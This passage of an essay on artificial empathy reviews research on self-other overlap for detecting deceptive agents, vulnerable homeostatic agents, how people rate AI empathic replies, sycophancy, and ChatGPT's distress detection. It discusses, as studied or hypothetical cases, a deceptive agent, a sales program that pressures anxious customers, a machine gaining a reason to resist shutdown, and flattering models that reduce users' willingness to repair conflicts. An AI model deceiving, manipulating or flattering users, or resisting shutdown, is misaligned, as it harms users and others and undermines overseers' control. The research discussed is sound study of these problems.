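But "self" in this experiment means what blue's network computes when red is out of sight, and "other" means what it computes when red is nearby. Making the two alike teaches blue to act as if red were not there. An agent that ignores its follower and walks straight to the goal will neither deceive nor help anyone. Carauleanu and colleagues could tell the deceptive agent from the honest one with up to 100 per cent accuracy by its lower self-other overlap. A blue agent that turned back to rescue red from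 the trap would presumably also have low overlap, because it would be responding to red's presence.

A model can be honest with Bob without caring about him or about whoever owns the house. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that later versions could increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, which would come closer to concern. But the model could then either adopt the user's preferences or assume that the user shares its own. In the second case, a program that values a sale would conclude that the anxious customer wants one. People who help well know that the other person's needs differ from theirs, and a review that Song and colleagues cite lists the ability to tell one's own feelings from another's as a component of empathy. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that some tasks need a clear boundary between self and other. They also say that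 their scenarios were simple and propose tests on models trained to hide their intentions over long periods, where this kind of honesty would matter most.

### Agents with something to lose

In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* that most work on artificial empathy deals with recognising and displaying emotions and leaves out the most important part, which is feeling them. A machine that can do both but has no feelings, they say, may behave like a sociopath. They propose making machines vulnerable in the way animals are. An animal has to keep its temperature, energy and other conditions within limits, a process called homeostasis, and it suffers when it fails. Artificial agents would have similar needs, so that things could go well or badly for them and they would have a basis for understanding what harm means to others.

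This would at least partly answer Perry's objection about sacrifice, because a vulnerable machine could give something up to help someone. It is uncertain whether the machine would also feel the loss, since a thermostat keeps a temperature within limits and few people think it feels anything.

Vulnerability also gives an agent needs that compete with other people's. Suppose the insurance program must make sales to keep running, so that a sale is worth 30 points to it instead of 10. With *w* = 1 and an 80 per cent belief that the user is anxious, pressing is now worth 30 − 15 = 15 and informing is still worth 10. The program therefore presses, as desperate people sometimes do, even though it judges the user as accurately as before and gives the user the same weight.

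In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man trained pairs of simulated agents that each had to maintain their own internal state. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, so the agent was worse off when its partner was in distress. The agents learned to help only in the second condition.

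In the terms of the insurance example, the connection between the agents served as *w*, and the designers had built it in, as in an assistance game. Their experiment is still useful because every agent had needs of its own, yet an agent that could see its partner's distress did not help unless that distress affected it too. People with high psychopathy scores are presumably as vulnerable to hunger and injury as anybody else, so if some of them do lack concern for others, vulnerability is not enough to produce concern in humans either.

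The capacity to suffer could still be necessary for felt concern, but neither a simulation nor a questionnaire can show whether concern is felt. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right that a machine can be made to suffer, its makers would owe it some concern. The machine would also have its own reason to resist being switched off, which assistance games were designed to remove.

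## Studies of people who receive empathic replies from AI

People react to a chatbot's kind words whether or not the chatbot can care about them, and psychologists have measured these reactions in thousands of volunteers. Their studies usually measure how empathic a reply seems and how it makes the recipient feel. Neither measure shows whether the chatbot correctly inferred the recipient's mental state. Suppose you tell a chatbot that your colleague wrote "fine, do it your way", and it replies that this sounds really hard and that your feelings make sense. You may find this comforting whether you are hurt, angry or ashamed of having pushed her, because the reply doesn't name a feeling and would fit any of these.

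### The same words from a person or a machine

Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people to find out how much the supposed author of a reply matters. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and then read a reply that GPT-4 had written in response. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that another participant had.

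In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), people who believed that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic than people who believed an AI had written it. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone picked at random from the "human" group would give a higher rating than someone picked at random from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect.

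Zhao repeated this study as a class project with 272 people and replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47. The average ratings were 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, so people who thought they were reading a machine's reply still found it very empathic.

A label cannot change how accurately a reply describes someone's feelings, so the gap between the groups shows that empathy ratings depend partly on something other than accuracy.

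In a later set of studies, the researchers had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding the person, sharing the person's feelings, or caring. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labelling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference to how empathic it seemed when it emphasised understanding. Replies that emphasised sharing feelings or caring seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them. Participants apparently accepted that a machine could understand them but discounted its claims to feel or care.

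Some participants could choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. Some chose to wait even when the person would only read their story and not reply, so they cannot have been hoping for a more accurate reply. This fits Perry's view that people value another person's attention in itself.

### Choosing a person but rating the machine higher

Studies that compare replies written by AI with replies written by people often favour the AI. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people read AI and human replies to other people's experiences. The readers rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even than those of trained crisis responders. They did so even when they knew who had written each reply, although labelling a reply as AI-written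 may lower its rating.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether to receive empathic replies from a human or an AI. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They then chose between a deck of replies marked "HUMAN" and a deck marked "AI", read a reply from it and rated the reply on seven-point scales. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers later sent them up to two replies. The labels were always truthful. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, except in the third study, which reused replies from the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

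| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead on empathy | AI's lead on "feeling heard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and writers chosen for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 148 people online, own situations | Other people online | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

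Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for people was consistent but modest, since 57 per cent is between 11 and 12 choices out of 20. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, which used better writers for the human replies but also different situations and AI replies.

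This may not be much of a paradox. Many people would prefer a friend's clumsy condolences to a stranger's card, even if they rated the card as better written, because they want the friend to know about their loss and respond to it.

The choices also make the ratings harder to compare. In the fourth study, participants read AI replies only to situations for which they had chosen AI. If people choose AI for problems they expect it to handle well, its replies will get higher ratings than they would for problems picked at random. But selection probably does not fully explain AI's higher ratings. Wenger and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak that assigned the source at random, and recipients in that study also rated AI replies higher on every measure.

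One of those measures was how accurate the reply seemed. Recipients can judge this well because they know their own situation. But a reply can seem accurate because, like a horoscope, it is general enough to suit almost anyone, so this rating cannot replace comparing a specific inference with the person's own report.

Wenger and colleagues also tested part of Perry's argument, that empathy matters to people because it takes effort. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an increase in empathy of about 1.00 point for human replies and 0.59 points for AI replies. Effort therefore seems to matter more when it comes from a person, as Perry would expect. Yet in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than humans had. They may have perceived effort in the text or answered as if the AI were a person.

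The human replies all came from strangers, so the results do not show how AI compares with a friend or partner. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent AI users did not tend to choose AI more than other people did. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available, but participants choosing between the two decks always had a human option.

### Experts, crowds and models as judges

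Developers who want to improve a chatbot's replies need someone to judge them, and asking experts about every conversation is expensive. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested whether language models could judge the replies instead. Three experts, many crowdworkers and three models judged 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The judges answered 21 questions from four frameworks, for example whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

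They measured agreement beyond chance with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a seven-point scale, a one-point disagreement therefore counts 1/36 as much as a six-point one.

| Comparison | Median weighted kappa over the 21 questions |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median rating | 0.60 |
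| Crowdworkers with the experts' median rating | 0.33 |

Gemini's 0.60 does not show that it judged better than an expert, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating and therefore easier to match. Gemini also did badly on one of the questions that matter most for safety, whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its kappa with the experts was 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts.

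Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different...", the experts considered it dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's, but a crowdworker marked it as validating. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained readers may give credit for good intentions.

Recipients seem to judge empathic replies differently from experts. One of the four frameworks mostly asks how a reply would make its recipient feel, and recipients had given their own ratings for six of its questions. The median kappa between experts and recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 between crowdworkers and recipients. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings to be polite, which would make them agree for the wrong reason. Still, it is hard to overrule a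 person's own answer about whether they felt cared for. A model that agrees with experts can check whether a reply follows good practice, but it may still be wrong about how the reply made the recipient feel.

### Feeling empathy without expressing it

In a second experiment in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants offered support to a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. A model then scored their replies from 1 to 5 on three behaviours that tend to make people feel heard (encouraging them to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding) and three that tend not to (giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions). The overall score is the total for the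 first three behaviours minus the total for the other three, and ranges from −12 to 12.

After their conversations, 87 per cent of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively. Questionnaires about people's general empathy explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in participants' scores. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but do not know how to put it into words.

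Some participants received coaching between conversations:

| Coaching | Gain in overall score (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Two short videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| Feedback from an AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The AI coach raised the overall score by nearly three points. Kumar and colleagues also asked 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. They estimate that a reader would choose a coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, though the curve they fitted to these choices implies about 58 per cent for a three-point difference. By either estimate, outside readers would often notice the improvement but would also often miss it.

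A program played the person in trouble, so nobody could be comforted. The scores also measure the behaviours the coach was teaching. Someone who cares a great deal but immediately suggests how to find a new job will get a low score, even though some recipients would be grateful for the suggestion. "Silent" may therefore be too strong a word for people who expressed their concern in a way that lowered their score.

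Language models scored highly when playing the supporter, but their replies resembled one another much more than people's did. A supporter can evidently score well by using a few stock moves in every conversation, which doesn't require working out how the other person feels. Encouraging people to talk, however, gives the supporter new information. Asking was the strategy that worked for Eyal and colleagues' couples, and coached participants did more of it. They may have become more accurate as well as better at sounding empathic, but the researchers scored only what they said, not what they inferred.

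### Replies that please without helping

If a user tells a chatbot that a colleague wrote "fine, do it your way" because she wants the user's release to fail, the chatbot has two people to understand, but only the user will rate its reply. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive replies into three kinds of behaviour that show why this matters.

| Behaviour | What it does | Example |
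|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Comforts the user | "No wonder that message upset you." |
| Reframe | Offers another way to see the situation | "Could she have been in a hurry?" |
| Endorse | Agrees with the user's view of events or people | "She's clearly trying to undermine you." |

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. The table shows how the two roles changed the scores, in standard deviations.

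| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The model was more comforting in the role of a friend or a therapist than with no role, but as a friend it agreed with users more and questioned them less. The changes in endorsement and reframing were fairly small. When 94 people without clinical training rated the helpfulness of a sample of the replies from 0 to 4, the averages were 2.73 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. These ratings alone would give a developer no reason to think that the friend and the therapist gave different kinds of support.

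Chi and colleagues also conclude that untrained people have particular trouble noticing endorsement, but the evidence for this is weak. The raters clearly missed a good deal of it. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 instances (60 per cent) that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. But they did only slightly better on reframing, finding 67 per cent, and with so few instances of endorsement, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. The trained annotators did not agree well about endorsement themselves (a kappa of 0.40).

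Endorsement can also be the right response. If the colleague really is trying to sabotage the release, "could she have been in a hurry?" is bad advice. The raters read replies to strangers' posts, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected the people who had written those posts.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who received advice from a flattering model with people who received advice from a non-flattering one. Those advised by the flattering model were significantly less willing to take steps to repair a conflict with another person, but they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again.

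The researchers found a possible reason in the text of the replies. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Its users may have felt well understood while giving less thought to the person they had quarrelled with. The study measured only what people intended to do, and a user who was in the right may have had little to repair. But a high rating from the user does not show that the advice was good for both people.

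A model may become flattering even if its developers want only a kinder tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on replies that had been rewritten to express empathy, validate feelings and sound like a trusted friend. The rewriting instructions required every factual detail to stay the same, but the trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. Perhaps warmth and agreement occur together so often in human conversation that a model trained on one also learns the other.

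An AI can probably be more comforting without agreeing with users more, since GPT-5.6 Luna was more comforting when it played a therapist but agreed with users slightly less. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Matthew Groh, who worked on both of Kumar and colleagues' studies, gives "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" as an example of over-validation. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone feels worthless without treating the feeling as a fact about the person.

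### Detecting distress in deployed assistants

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that taught ChatGPT's default model to recognise signs of distress, calm a conversation and direct people to professional care. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October.

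OpenAI also estimated how often such signs appear. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the first two estimates below, which are based on 800 million weekly users, and *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* gives the third.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users each week | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
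| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These estimates are inferred from what people write. They would exclude a user who is planning suicide but talks only about work, and might include a novelist who asks for help with a character's farewell letter. Small error rates also matter a lot when a state is this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania would produce 800,000 false positives a week, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for that category.

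OpenAI says the update reduced the number of ChatGPT replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. For emotional attachment, the reduction was about 80 per cent, while expert evaluations found a 42 per cent improvement over the previous model. Such figures can show that a model handles worrying messages more as experts would like, but they do not measure how many of the people it responded to were in danger or whether they were safer afterwards.

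For some purposes, it is acceptable for an assistant to be wrong fairly often. Mentioning a helpline to a novelist does little harm, whereas missing someone in danger may do a lot. To measure how often the assistant makes each kind of mistake, researchers would need to follow up consenting users, including some it had not flagged, and have clinicians assess them without knowing what the assistant had inferred.

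### Testing accuracy and benefit together

User ratings can show whether people find a reply comforting, which version they prefer and whether they would use the system again. Feeling less alone for an evening is a real benefit, and the recipient is the best judge of it. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether the reply identified the recipient's feelings correctly or whether following its advice helped.

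An experiment could measure all of this for an ordinary problem, such as a disagreement between two colleagues:

1. Both colleagues privately record what they feel and what they believe about the other.
2. One of them, the user, describes the disagreement to a language model. Before it replies, the model gives probabilities for what each colleague feels and believes.
3. The researchers choose at random whether the model may then read the user's private record, and whether it replies in a warm or a plain style. They keep the replies equally long.
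4. The user rates the reply immediately. A week later, both colleagues say how they feel and whether they have settled the matter.

The first two steps test the model's accuracy and calibration against the colleagues' own reports. The third varies how much the model knows about the user, without deliberately misleading anyone. Researchers need this variation because people who are easy to read may also recover more easily, so a correlation between accurate replies and better outcomes would not show that accuracy had helped.

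If warm replies got higher ratings whether or not the model had read the private record, but more pairs settled their disagreement when it had, warmth would explain the ratings and better information about the user would explain the additional settlements. If the record affected neither ratings nor settlements, more accurate inferences about the user's feelings might not help much in this situation, and developers could concentrate on tone and advice.

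When a user asks a model about a conflict with a colleague, a study needs the colleague's report as well as the user's. The user may feel better a week later because the model agreed that the colleague was in the wrong, and the colleague may have had to deal with the consequences.
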